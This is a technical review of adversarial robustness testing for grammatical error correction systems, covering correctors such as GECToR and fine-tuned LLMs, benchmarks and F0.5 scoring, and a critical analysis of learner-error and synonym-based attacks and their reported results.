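# Adversarial robustness testing of grammatical error correction systems

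## Grammar correctors, their benchmarks and what an attack on them means

Grammatical error correction is the automatic repair of mistakes in written text. A grammatical error correction system, or corrector, takes a sentence with mistakes (the source sentence) and returns a corrected one. Given "I likes to drive a bicycle", it should return "I like to ride a bicycle". *Grammatical Error Correction*, a survey of the field by Bryant, Yuan and colleagues (2023), uses this example. "Likes" breaks a rule of grammar, but "drive" is only the wrong verb for a bicycle. Correctors also have to repair spelling and punctuation, so the name of the task is a little too narrow.

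An adversarial test of a grammar corrector deliberately changes the source sentence, usually by a word or two, and measures how much worse the corrections get. The idea comes from other parts of machine learning, and applying it to grammar correction causes problems, mostly because of how correctors produce text and how researchers score it.

### How a corrector produces its output

A sequence-to-sequence corrector treats the task as translation from faulty English into sound English, and writes the whole sentence anew. An encoder first turns the source sentence into numerical vectors. A decoder then writes the output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the source sentence and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole output y, given a source sentence x,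 is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at each step, which can produce a less probable phrase overall. Suppose the decoder has written "I like to" and gives "drive" a probability of 0.6 and "ride" 0.4. Greedy decoding takes "drive". But if "a bicycle" has a probability of 0.5 after "drive" and 0.9 after "ride", then "drive a bicycle" has a probability of 0.30 and "ride a bicycle" 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several unfinished sentences, extending each of them, and dropping all but the most probable at every step. With a beam of two, the decoder keeps both "drive" and "ride" after the first step, so it can find the more probable "ride a bicycle".

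The decoder also has to reproduce the words that were already right, such as "I", "to" and "bicycle", and nothing in this procedure prevents it from changing them.

An edit-based corrector tags each source token with an edit, and tokens tagged "keep" stay as they were. The best-known example is GECToR, which Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues (2020) built at the writing-software company Grammarly. GECToR has 5,000 possible tags. Two of them keep or delete a token, 1,167 append a particular word after it, and 3,802 replace it with a particular word. The remaining 29 perform grammatical operations such as making a noun singular or changing the form of a verb. For the bicycle sentence, the right tags are "change the verb form" on "likes", "replace with *ride*" on "drive", and "keep" everywhere else. If GECToR had no "replace with *ride*" tag, it could not make that replacement. Omelianchuk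 and colleagues calculated that the 5,000 tags cover 98.1% of the errors in CoNLL-2014, a standard test set.

GECToR predicts one tag per token, all in parallel, which makes it up to ten times as fast as a sequence-to-sequence corrector with a wide beam. However, a token can receive only one edit per pass, and no tag depends on the edits chosen for neighbouring tokens, so GECToR runs several times over its own output. In one of the paper's examples, "A ten years old boy go school" becomes "A ten-years old boy goes school" after the first pass and "A ten-year-old boy goes to school" after the second. The third pass adds the full stop. The first two passes make most of the corrections.

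Large language models now do the same job. They also generate a new sentence token by token, so they count here as sequence-to-sequence correctors, although most have no separate encoder. They can be fine-tuned, which means trained further, on pairs of faulty and corrected sentences. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, did this with Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, using the instruction "Correct the following text, making only minimal changes where necessary." In the last stage of training, they showed the model only sentences with errors, and then, at a lower learning rate, only sentences that needed no correction.

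The other way is to prompt a commercial model without changing its weights. When simply asked to fix the errors, such models over-correct, meaning they change text that needed no change. A model might turn the bicycle sentence into "I enjoy cycling", which is good English but changes far more than the writer's errors required. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, reduced this with longer instructions. Their best system gives Google's Gemini 3.1-Pro a list of what to fix and what to leave alone, a handful of worked examples, and fifteen sentences per request. They began batching sentences to save money, but found that the models made fewer edits per sentence as the batches grew. How a prompted corrector edits a sentence therefore depends partly on the unrelated sentences sent with it.

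### The test sets and their scores

Researchers compare correctors on a few published collections of real writing that human annotators have corrected. Each human correction is called a reference, and a collection used exactly as published is called a clean test set. Bryant and colleagues describe the four collections that recur in work on adversarial testing.

| Clean test set | Test sentences | References per sentence | Writers |
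|---|---|---|---|
| FCE | about 2,700 | 1 | Intermediate learners sitting a Cambridge exam |
| CoNLL-2014 | about 1,300 | 2 official, 16 added later | Students at the National University of Singapore |
| JFLEG | 747 | 4 | Learners of unspecified level |
| BEA-2019 | about 4,500 | 5 | Learners of all levels, and native-speaking undergraduates |

CoNLL-2014 is the most used benchmark and one of the narrowest, with fifty essays on two topics, genetic testing and social media. BEA-2019 is the broadest. Its organisers keep the test references private and score submissions on a competition website, so an outsider who alters the test sentences cannot alter the references to match. JFLEG's annotators rewrote sentences until they sounded fluent, whereas annotators of the other sets mostly made the fewest changes needed to correct a sentence.

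To score a corrector, a program extracts the changes between the source sentence and the corrector's output, then checks them against the changes in the reference. The same change can be divided in more than one way. Turning "has eating" into "was eaten" is either one edit of two words or two edits of one word each, and a corrector should not lose points over the difference. The M2 scorer, the standard tool for CoNLL-2014, tries the possible groupings and keeps the one that agrees best with the reference. If a sentence has several references, it uses whichever gives the corrector the best result. ERRANT, the standard tool for BEA-2019, uses linguistic information to align the two sentences, then labels every edit by type, such as a missing determiner or a wrong verb tense. The two tools can give different scores for the same output, so CoNLL-2014 and BEA-2019 scores are not directly comparable.

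Both tools report F0.5, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the corrector's edits that appear in the reference. Recall (R) is the share of the reference's edits that the corrector made.

F0.5 = (1.25 × P × R) / (0.25 × P + R)

Suppose a corrector changes "I likes to drive a bicycle" to "I like to drive the bicycle". It has made one right edit ("likes" to "like") and one needless edit ("a" to "the"), and has missed one ("drive" to "ride"). Precision, recall and F0.5 are all 0.5. A corrector that changes only "likes" to "like" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F0.5 is 0.625 / 0.75, or 0.83. One that makes both repairs and two needless changes has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F0.5 is 0.625 / 1.125, or 0.56. In practice the scorer adds up the edits over the whole test set before calculating these scores, and papers usually multiply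 the result by 100.

F0.5 penalizes a wrong correction more than a missed error, on the view that bad advice harms a learner more. Developers tune their systems accordingly. Omelianchuk and colleagues added a constant bonus to GECToR's "keep" tag and a threshold below which it leaves a sentence alone. On CoNLL-2014, this raised precision from 66.7 to 77.5 and lowered recall from 49.9 to 40.2, for a net gain of almost three points of F0.5. Staruch and colleagues got a similar effect by tripling the learning rate in the stage of training on error-free sentences. Precision on the BEA-2019 development set rose from 65.1 to 73.5, and recall fell from 58.3 to 50.1. Correctors that score well on these benchmarks therefore leave many errors uncorrected by design, so a test that plants new errors and counts those left uncorrected will find some in any case.

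GLEU, the measure for JFLEG, needs no edits. It rewards sequences of up to four words that appear in both the output and the reference but not in the source sentence, and penalises those that appear in both the output and the source sentence but not in the reference.

### What a high score leaves out

By 2022, correctors had outscored people on this scale. Qorib and Ng (2022), in *Grammatical Error Correction*, used a version of CoNLL-2014 with ten references per sentence. They scored each of the ten annotators against the other nine, which gave a human baseline of 72.58. Under the same procedure, T5, a sequence-to-sequence model, scored 78.63, and a combination of two GECToR models scored 80.91.

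Qorib and Ng did not believe that the systems corrected better than people, and their reasons are persuasive. Even with nine references, T5 scored zero on 9.1% of the sentences and GECToR on 12.8%. On the BEA-2019 development set the shares were 27% and 29.9%, though each sentence there has only one reference, so a valid correction is more likely to score zero. Qorib and Ng then read 100 outputs, starting from the lowest scores. Neither system could do much to correct "The first place was gotting by us", which the annotator had rewritten as "We won first place". Both left "get alone with his or her companion" unchanged, although the sentence was about enjoying a trip and obviously meant "get along". A system that receives one sentence at a time could not correct some of the errors, such as "private care" for "private cars" in an essay on car ownership.

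One of Qorib and Ng's examples is weaker. Both correctors changed "There are a little kitchen, a great bedroom…" to "There is", which Qorib and Ng count as a failure to recognize that the list is plural. But many careful writers would use "there is" before a list that starts with a singular noun, so the example may reflect a strict reference correction more than a fault in the correctors.

In their measurements, both correctors did better on sentences in which fewer than 5% of the tokens were wrong, and much worse on ordinary web pages than on student essays. On text from government, university and museum sites, T5 scored 28.51 and GECToR 33.07, against 65.07 and 66.05 on CoNLL-2014 with its usual references. Denser errors and unfamiliar text therefore go with lower scores even without an attack. An attack that adds errors, or makes a sentence read less like a student essay, has to lower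 scores by more than those factors alone would.

The same figures show how much scores depend on the references. T5 scores 65.07 on CoNLL-2014 under standard scoring and 78.63 when scored against nine references. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,730 corrections in which a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o departed from the reference. Two other language models judged which version was better, and human annotators settled the cases where they disagreed. GPT-4o's version was judged better in 35.61% of cases and the reference in 26.24%, while the remaining 38.15% were ties. The exact split deserves some caution, because language models may well favour the style of other language models and humans agreed with the automatic judges only 82% of the time. Even with a generous allowance for this, a large share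 of the corrections counted as errors are not errors.

The references also contain plain mistakes. Staruch and colleagues found this by accident while using a language model to tidy the spacing of the corrected sentences in several training and development sets. The model kept making other changes too, and when they checked a sample by hand, most of these changes fixed errors that the original annotators had missed. They estimate that at least 5% of the references in the BEA-2019 development set and at least 6% of those in the FCE training set are wrong.

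Essays are also a poor source of some kinds of grammar, because students writing about a topic such as genetic testing rarely ask questions or give orders. Koyama, Mita and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, had two English teachers write faulty sentences for 263 grammar points, with exactly one error in each sentence, such as "That pants are too big". They tested an older sequence-to-sequence model, GECToR and GPT-4 on these sentences. GPT-4 corrected 85% of the errors on average, the older model 77% and GECToR 58%. GECToR corrected none of the errors for eight of the grammar points, and every model did worst at the highest level of difficulty. Each grammar point has only six sentences, so the scores for individual grammar points mean little, since one sentence can change a score by about 17 percentage points. The overall pattern, which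 standard test sets could not have revealed, is more reliable.

Labib and colleagues report that their fine-tuned GPT-4o corrected 96% of the spelling errors in the BEA-2019 development set, but only 48% of wrongly chosen verbs and 41% of wrongly chosen nouns. This matters for adversarial work because an attack that replaces one real word with another introduces the kind of error that even recent correctors handle poorly.

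The best scores have nevertheless kept rising slowly. The table gives F0.5 for single systems. The GECToR results come from Omelianchuk and colleagues, the Gemini results from Karpo and Chernodub, and the rest from Staruch and colleagues.

| System | Year | CoNLL-2014 | BEA-2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECToR (one model) | 2020 | 65.3 | 72.4 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 2021 | 68.75 | 75.88 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 2025 | 70.26 | 75.91 |
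| Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuned | 2025 | 68.89 | 78.70 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro, prompted | 2026 | 67.08 | 78.32 |

Over six years, much larger models have raised scores by about five points on CoNLL-2014 and six on BEA-2019. A combination of several older systems had already reached 79.9 on BEA-2019 in 2022, according to the survey by Bryant and colleagues. The references omit many valid corrections, so part of the remaining gap to 100 probably cannot be closed. For a prompted model, the instructions matter as much as the model. With a one-line request, Gemini 3.1-Pro scores 48.30 on CoNLL-2014, almost 19 points below its best.

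Karpo and Chernodub add that commercial models may have been trained on CoNLL-2014, since its sentences and references are public. That would inflate clean scores. It could also exaggerate the effect of an attack, because altering a memorised sentence removes the benefit of memorisation, regardless of how the change affects the grammar.

### What counts as an attack

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the source sentence, and a clean test set whose source sentences have been perturbed is an attack set. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hard Samples*, give a formal definition of a successful attack. Let C be the corrector, x a source sentence, y its correct version, and x′ the altered source sentence. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

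C(x′) ≠ y and sim(x, x′) ≥ δ

where sim measures how similar two sentences are and δ is the lowest similarity the tester accepts. The output is wrong even though the input has barely changed.

The definition fits a classifier well. For example, a sentiment classifier labels a film review positive or negative. If a tester changes "a dreadful film" to "an awful film", the review is as negative as before. The right answer y is unchanged, so a classifier that now answers "positive" is clearly wrong.

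A corrector outputs a sentence that takes most of its words from the input. If an attack replaces "bicycle" with "bike" in the running example, a flawless corrector returns "I like to ride a bike". Because this output differs from y, the definition counts the attack as a success even though the correction is right. Other small changes remove an error from the input. Changing "I" to "She" makes "likes" correct, and changing "bicycle" to "car" makes "drive" correct. A corrector that still made the old edits after such a change would be wrong, but scoring against the old reference would reward it.

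The obvious fix is to compare C(x′) with y′, a correct version of the altered sentence, but y′ has to come from somewhere. An automatic attack on a thousand sentences can produce y′ only by copying its own change into the reference, which works for "bike" but not for "car". Having people correct the altered sentences would solve the problem, but it is expensive.

The formula's second gap is that it does not require the corrector to have been right about x before the attack. On the BEA-2019 development set, T5 scored zero on more than a quarter of the sentences as published, and many of those would pass for adversarial examples without any alteration. A count of failures on an attack set is therefore meaningful only when compared with the count for the same sentences before they were altered.

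Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the target model. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, typically the probabilities that a sequence-to-sequence corrector assigns to its output tokens, which show where in the sentence the model is least certain. Wang and Zheng published a white-box attack on sequence-to-sequence correctors in 2020. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit sentences and read the output, like an ordinary user of a commercial model. A tester can give the altered sentences from a white-box attack to any corrector, but they exploit weaknesses of the original model that other models may not share. Recent systems are likely to share some weaknesses. Labib and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMA 3.3 across 54 error types and found that the types one model corrected often were almost exactly those the other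 corrected often (a rank correlation of 0.947).

The most important difference between tests is whether they alter the errors in a sentence. Some tests add errors. If a tester changes "a bicycle" to "an bicycle", the right answer is still exactly "I like to ride a bicycle", so the formal definition applies unchanged. But the corrector now has three errors to repair instead of two, so a lower score is unsurprising. It is more informative to measure how many of the added errors the corrector repairs and whether it still repairs the original ones. The added error must also be recoverable. If the tester replaces "bicycle" with another noun that makes sense in the sentence, no reader could work out the original word, and the corrector should not be faulted for failing to restore it.

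Other tests leave the errors alone and change words unrelated to them. "I likes to drive a tricycle" needs the same two edits as the version with "bicycle". The corrected sentence should differ from the old reference but the edits should not, so a tester has to compare edits. If a corrector repairs "likes" next to "bicycle" but misses it next to "tricycle", no teacher would say the second sentence was harder. Such a failure is much closer to the original idea of an adversarial example, but testing for it takes more work because somebody has to check that each swapped word has no bearing on the error. "Tricycle" passes that check, but "car" fails because "drive a car" is correct.

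## Adding learner-like errors where the corrector is least certain

In *Improving Grammatical Error Correction Models with Purpose-Built Adversarial Examples*, Wang and Zheng (2020) designed a white-box attack that adds errors to a sentence, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. They took real errors made by English learners and placed them at the words the corrector was least certain about. They rejected synonyms, which attacks on classifiers usually use, as unsuited to the task.

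Wang and Zheng mainly wanted the altered sentences as training material, because the standard training set had only about 640,000 sentence pairs. But the sentences also served as a test, and as far as they knew, nobody had shown before that correctors have adversarial examples.

### Finding the uncertain words

The attack begins by running the corrector and recording the probability it gave to each token it wrote. The logarithm of that probability is the positional score:

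g(yᵢ) = log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x)

Here x is the source sentence and yᵢ is the token at position i of the output. A probability of 1 gives a score of 0, and lower probabilities give negative scores, such as about −0.05 for 0.95, −0.69 for 0.5 and −3 for 0.05.

The score belongs to a word in the output, but an attacker can only change the input, so the attack has to work out which source token each output token came from. It uses the corrector's attention weights for this. Whenever the decoder writes a token, it compares its current state with the encoder's vector for every source token, and the result determines how much each source token contributes to the next word:

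αᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

The vector qᵢ comes from the decoder's state at output position i, kⱼ comes from the encoder's vector for source token j, and d is the number of entries in each vector. A large product means a close match. Dividing by √d stops the products from growing with d, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1 over the source sentence. The attack links yᵢ to the source token with the largest weight.

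This alignment is crude because it gives every output token exactly one source token, even an inserted word with no counterpart in the source. The Transformer that Wang and Zheng attacked (the standard sequence-to-sequence architecture of the time) also has six decoder layers with sixteen attention heads each. Each head computes its own weights, and Wang and Zheng do not explain which weights they used.

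A source token counts as vulnerable if its output token scores below a threshold ε. To make training data, Wang and Zheng set ε to −0.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.82, and changed at most six tokens per sentence. For their tests they needed an error in every sentence, so they raised ε to 0, which makes practically every token vulnerable. They added one or three errors, presumably at the lowest-scoring tokens, which they describe as the targets, but the printed algorithm has no step for ranking tokens.

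Wang and Zheng found that low scores fall mostly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and on words that are rare or missing from the model's vocabulary. Articles and prepositions usually score high when they are right and lower when they are wrong. The likely reason is that they have fewer alternatives. English has only a few articles, and the rest of the sentence normally rules out all but one, whereas many nouns could follow "for some rare". The decoder has the writer's noun as input, but the training data include many sentences where the writer chose the wrong noun, so some of the probability goes to other words. With a rare word, the model also has little evidence from training that the word fits.

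Wang and Zheng welcomed this side effect because models that generate artificial errors for training produce mostly wrong articles and prepositions. Attacking low-scoring words produces more varied errors.

A low score is only an indirect sign of weakness, however, because it measures doubt about the current word, and the attack does not check whether the corrector could repair an error in the same place. In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) measured weakness more directly in classifiers. They deleted each word in turn and ranked the words by how far the probability of the model's answer fell. They then worked down the ranking, trying every learner error that fitted each word and keeping the most harmful one, and stopped when the answer changed. This takes many runs of the model per sentence but needs no attention weights.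 Wang and Zheng's attack finds its positions from a single output and inserts an error there without testing whether a different error would do more damage.

### Choosing the error

The errors come from a table that Wang and Zheng built from the BEA-2019 training set, which pairs each faulty sentence with its correction. For each correct word, the table lists the wrong words that learners wrote in its place and the sentences where they wrote them.

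If the table offers several wrong words, the attack favours those from sentences that resemble the one under attack. Each candidate i gets a weight:

wᵢ = max(s(c, cᵢ′), 0.1)

where c is the sentence under attack, cᵢ′ is the learner's sentence and s is a similarity score based on edit distance. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sentence into the other, so s compares wording and takes no account of meaning. The minimum of 0.1 gives candidates from very different sentences a small chance. The algorithm then draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each candidate, raises it to the power 1/wᵢ, and picks the candidate with the highest result. Each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to its weight.

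The attack also discards candidates whose part of speech differs from that of the original word, because learners make different mistakes with the noun "change" than with the verb "change".

Many words never appear in the table because no learner in the training set got them wrong. For these the attack falls back on rules:

| Type of word | What the rule does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | Switches between singular and plural | "disease" to "diseases" |
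| Verb | Changes the tense or form | "give" to "gave" |
| Adjective | Turns it into an adverb, or uses a synonym | "rare" to "rarely" |
| Adverb | Turns it into an adjective, or uses a synonym | "absolutely" to "absolute" |
| Number or proper noun | Leaves it alone | |
| Punctuation mark | Deletes it | |
| Anything else | Deletes it, or puts in a marker for an unknown word | |

Articles, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions do not need a rule, since the table of learner errors covers them all.

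The fragment "However for some rare diseases,", from Tang and colleagues' examples, shows how the steps fit together. It lacks a comma after "However". Suppose the corrector adds the comma and gives "rare" a probability of 0.55, the new comma 0.75, "for" 0.80, and every other token at least 0.90. (These probabilities are invented, as are the weights below.) The positional scores are −0.60 for "rare", −0.29 for the comma and −0.22 for "for", so all three are below −0.2. "Rare" and "for" have obvious counterparts in the source, but the comma doesn't, so the uncertainty about it is assigned to whichever source token has the largest attention weight, perhaps "However".

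Next the attack looks up "rare". Suppose learners have written "seldom", "scarce" and "few" where "rare" was correct, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The algorithm draws 0.7 for "seldom", 0.5 for "scarce" and 0.9 for "few". It raises these to the powers 1/0.6, 1/0.3 and 1/0.1, which gives 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35, so it picks "seldom" even though "few" had the highest draw. The source sentence is now "However for some seldom diseases," and the correct answer is still "However, for some rare diseases,". The corrector now has two errors to repair instead of one, and any fluent reader could repair both.

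Many of the planted errors are less fair than this one. Wang and Zheng illustrate their method with a sentence that ends "whether this matter is or is not your business". The attack changes "should give" to "should gave", "is not" to "isn't", and "your business" to "their business". Only "should gave" is a mistake. "Isn't" is an ordinary contraction, and nothing in the sentence shows whose business the matter is, so a perfect corrector would fix the first change and leave the other two.

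The fallback rules cause the same trouble. "She fed the cat" can turn into "She feeds the cat" or "She fed the cats", both of which are correct English. When a rule deletes an unusual word, the corrector has to guess what it was. Wang and Zheng report no human check of the altered sentences, so nobody knows how many of the added errors a careful editor could repair.

### The version called Mapping & Rules

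In 2023, Tang and colleagues reused the attack as one of four ways to alter the standard test sets, and called it Mapping & Rules. "Mapping" refers to the table of learner errors, which they built by using ERRANT to align faulty and corrected sentences from the public learner corpora.

For a sequence-to-sequence corrector, they generate five candidate outputs by beam search and keep the most probable one. They align it with the source using a function in fairseq, a toolkit for such models. They also replace the fixed threshold with the average probability of the tokens in the sentence, so any source token whose aligned output token has a below-average probability can receive an error.

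In the example, the seven output tokens average about 0.85, so "rare", "for" and the new comma qualify again. The two thresholds differ more on easy sentences. If the corrector gives every token a probability of at least 0.95, a threshold of −0.2 marks nothing, but some tokens will still fall below the average unless all the probabilities are equal. Mapping & Rules therefore also alters words to which the corrector gave a very high probability. Longer sentences will tend to have more candidates.

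An edit-based corrector needs no alignment, because each tag already belongs to a source token. Tang and colleagues average the probabilities of the corrector's chosen tags over the sentence and mark the tokens whose tag probability is below that average.

This makes the attack simple to apply to both architectures, but the probabilities do not measure the same thing. A sequence-to-sequence corrector that outputs "rare" divides the probability among all the words in its vocabulary, while GECToR, when it tags "rare" as "keep", divides it among the possible edits. A tag probably gets a low probability where another edit is also plausible, for instance at a doubtful article or a missing comma. Wang and Zheng's finding about nouns and verbs may therefore not hold for GECToR, and Tang and colleagues do not report which parts of speech their attack selected in either architecture.

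Their weighting also seems to differ from the original. Their similarity score, as defined, compares the sentence with its own altered version instead of with the sentence in which a learner made the mistake. Any two single-word replacements alter a sentence by about the same amount, so the weights would be nearly equal and the choice of error close to random. They also do not mention the part-of-speech filter, which may be why "seldom", normally an adverb, replaced the adjective "rare".

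The full attack on the example also replaced "for", which gave "However within some seldom diseases,". In another example, the source has "absolute right or wrong" where it should have "absolutely". The attack leaves that error in place and changes "or" to "than". In a third, it changes "belongs" to "belong" next to a misspelling of "privacy". An editor could repair most of these, although "within some rare diseases" might be acceptable in the right context.

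These sentences all had errors before the attack, which is a problem for both papers. Wang and Zheng wrote their algorithm for a grammatical sentence, where any wrong word adds an error. Most CoNLL-2014 sentences already contain errors, and a corrector is likely to be uncertain there. An attack aimed at uncertain words may well replace an existing error with a different one, without increasing the total. Neither paper mentions a safeguard against this.

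Tang and colleagues also made three versions of CoNLL-2014 with exactly one, two or three attacked positions per sentence. For these, they attacked the tokens with the lowest probability and recorded the positions so that they could check whether a corrector had restored each word.

It is unclear whether they attacked each of their seven correctors with its own set of sentences. They give separate procedures for sequence-to-sequence and edit-based correctors, which would fit each model having its own set. But they describe the result as one attack set per method for each standard test set, and never mention sets for individual models. They also scored GPT-3.5, a commercial OpenAI model, on Mapping & Rules sentences without describing any attack on it. A shared set seems more likely, though they do not say which model's probabilities they would have used to make it.

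How the correctors' scores can be compared depends on whether they were all tested on the same set of sentences or each on its own. If they shared a set, at most one corrector was tested on errors aimed at its own weak points, and it would have been at a disadvantage. If each had its own set, every corrector was tested on an attack designed for it, but a difference in scores could come from the sentences as much as from the correctors.

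### Results on correctors from 2019 and 2020

Wang and Zheng ran their attack on CoNLL-2014 and averaged the results over ten runs, because the choice of errors is partly random. They appear to have attacked each model separately. Four of the models had no adversarial training. One was a plain Transformer trained only on learner data. Two others had the same architecture but were first trained on 1.2 million newspaper sentences with artificial errors, one with random noise and the other with errors generated by a model (back-translation). The fourth was a stronger published system by Zhao and colleagues (2019), which has a mechanism for copying words from the source.

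| Corrector | F0.5, clean | F0.5, one error added | F0.5, three added | Correction rate, one added | Correction rate, three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 49.1 | 36.3 | 24.9 | 18.9% | 18.8% |
| Trained on random noise | 53.3 | 36.3 | 24.7 | 12.8% | 12.6% |
| Trained on back-translation | 53.6 | 37.2 | 25.7 | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 59.5 | 43.4 | 31.7 | 16.7% | 19.5% |

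Wang and Zheng lead their argument with the system of Zhao and colleagues. Adding one error per sentence lowered its F0.5 from about 0.59 to 0.434, and adding three lowered it to 0.317. These drops are large but hard to reconcile with the rest of the table.

On the clean test set, this system had a precision of 68.6% and a recall of 38.9%. Suppose that sentences averaged 2.5 errors before the attack, and that the system repaired those as well as before, repaired 16.7% of the added errors and left the rest alone. Recall would drop to 33%, but precision would rise to 72%, because a missed error does not count as a wrong edit. F0.5 would fall from 0.595 to 0.58. With one or three original errors per sentence, it would still be between 0.56 and 0.58. Missed errors alone therefore cannot bring the score close to 0.434.

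The added errors may have provoked many wrong edits, either to the planted word or to its neighbours. The scoring could also explain the result, because the M2 scorer reads the source sentence from the same file as the reference edits. If that file still holds the unaltered sentence, the scorer counts any added error that survives in the output as a change made by the corrector, which lowers precision. Under this assumption, the same calculation gives 0.42 for one added error, close to the reported 0.434, and 0.27 for three, against the reported 0.317. For the plain Transformer, it gives 0.37 and 0.24, against the reported 0.363 and 0.249.

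Wang and Zheng do not describe how they handled the source sentences and references in scoring, so the match is not proof. But it is close enough that the fall in F0.5 is a doubtful measure of weakness. The correction rate, which is the share of planted errors that the corrector repaired, does not have this problem.

By that measure the four models did badly, repairing between 12.8% and 19.7% of the planted errors when each sentence had one. On the clean test set they had repaired between 33% and 39% of the writers' own errors, so they were roughly half as likely to repair a planted error. Some of that difference must come from planted "errors" that were good English or that nobody could have undone.

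The rates hardly change between one added error and three. Three of the models stayed within 0.2 points, and the system of Zhao and colleagues improved by almost three points. If errors made each other harder to repair, the rates should have fallen. The second and third errors probably went to positions where the corrector was less uncertain, which may have hidden some of this effect. Still, there is no sign here that correctors break down when a sentence has several errors close together.

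Wang and Zheng did not measure the correction rate with the same kinds of errors placed at random, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the effect came from targeting uncertain words and how much from the errors themselves. (They did compare random and low-scoring positions for generating training data, and the low-scoring positions worked somewhat better.) Yin and colleagues included such a control when they tested classifiers. Errors placed at random, in the proportions found in learners' essays, changed the model's answer in 2 to 10% of cases. Errors chosen by search changed it in 29% of cases on average, while altering fewer words. That search selected both the position and the error, and tested each error before using it. Wang and Zheng's attack does not test errors first, so it probably gains less from targeting.

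Wang and Zheng made random noise for pre-training by giving every token a 10% chance of deletion, a 10% chance of replacement and a 10% chance of an extra token beside it, then shuffling the words slightly. The resulting sentences contain phrases such as "give you an as idea", which no learner would write. Pre-training on them raised F0.5 on the clean test set from 49.1 to 53.3 but lowered the correction rate for planted errors from 18.9% to 12.8%. After one added error, the models with and without this pre-training had the same F0.5.

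The noise-trained model's low repair rate seems to have more to do with the type of artificial error it was trained on than with caution. It does make fewer edits than the plain Transformer, with higher precision (62.7% against 53.3%) and lower recall (33.4% against 37.3%). But the model trained on back-translation is just as cautious, with 62.5% precision and 34.2% recall, and it repaired 19.7% of the planted errors. Wang and Zheng trained both models on the same newspaper sentences with the same settings, so the obvious difference is the type of artificial error. They suspect that random noise teaches the model to handle damage unrelated to grammar. The back-translation model also had an advantage in this test, because it learned from errors modelled on the same learner data that supplied the attack.

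Wang and Zheng extend the conclusion to the system of Zhao and colleagues, which was also trained on random noise, and call it less robust than its plain version. The evidence for this is weak, since they did not test a version trained without the noise. Zhao and colleagues' system repaired fewer errors than Wang and Zheng's own plain Transformer when each sentence had one error (16.7% against 18.9%) and slightly more when each had three (19.5% against 18.8%). It also differs from the Transformer in its copying mechanism, which alone could make it more likely to leave a wrong word in place.

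The correction rates by part of speech, with one added error per sentence, are as follows:

| Corrector | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Adverbs | Prepositions | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 19.8% | 23.8% | 13.8% | 14.9% | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| Trained on random noise | 12.6% | 13.0% | 10.6% | 10.8% | 12.0% | 18.9% |
| Trained on back-translation | 23.1% | 15.4% | 21.2% | 13.6% | 20.5% | 22.2% |
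| Zhao and colleagues | 6.5% | 14.9% | 3.0% | 6.2% | 15.6% | 26.4% |

Three of the four models did worst on adjectives and adverbs. Wang and Zheng's explanation is that whether an adjective is right depends heavily on the words around it. The attack may be another cause, because adjectives and adverbs are the only words that its fallback rules can replace with a synonym. A suitable synonym isn't an error, so a corrector shouldn't change it back to the original word.

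Wang and Zheng also say that preposition errors are inherently hard to correct, even for native speakers. The results for these four models do not fit that claim particularly well. The plain Transformer corrected preposition errors slightly more often than noun errors, and the system of Zhao and colleagues corrected them more than twice as often as noun errors. With three added errors, the plain Transformer's rate drops from 20.8% to 11.2% for prepositions and from 24.5% to 14.3% for pronouns, although its overall rate stays the same. Such large drops suggest that some of these figures are based on few errors, but Wang and Zheng do not report how many there were of each type.

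All these correctors are small and old by current standards. The plain Transformer has 213 million parameters, and its clean score of 49.1 is about 20 points below the best systems of 2025. Researchers still use attacks of this general form on newer models. *CoCoGEC* (2026) attacked Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, at one to five word positions per sentence. At every number of attacked positions, the ordinary model had a lower F0.5 and restored a smaller share of attacked words and sentences than a version with additional training against altered input.

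## Replacing words with synonyms and antonyms

Besides drawing replacement words from learners' mistakes, Tang and colleagues replaced the tokens a corrector was least certain about with synonyms in one altered version of each test set and with antonyms in another. They describe these swaps as grammatical errors that people may make. That description is odd, because a synonym that fits its sentence is not an error, and an antonym often produces a correct sentence with a different meaning.

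### Where the new words come from

WordNet, a database from Princeton University, covers English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It groups words by sense. Each sense has a definition and a set of words that can express it, so a word with several senses appears in several sets. In NLTK, a Python toolkit that gives programs access to WordNet, one sense of the noun "salt" includes "salt", "saltiness" and "salinity". Table salt belongs to a different set. WordNet leaves out articles, prepositions and pronouns, so an attack that relies on it can only change content words.

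PPDB, the Paraphrase Database, holds pairs of English words and phrases extracted automatically from translated texts. Two English expressions count as paraphrases if translators have used the same foreign phrase for both. This method finds many pairs that no dictionary lists, but an ambiguous foreign word can link unrelated English words. The Spanish "banco", for example, means both "bank" and "bench".

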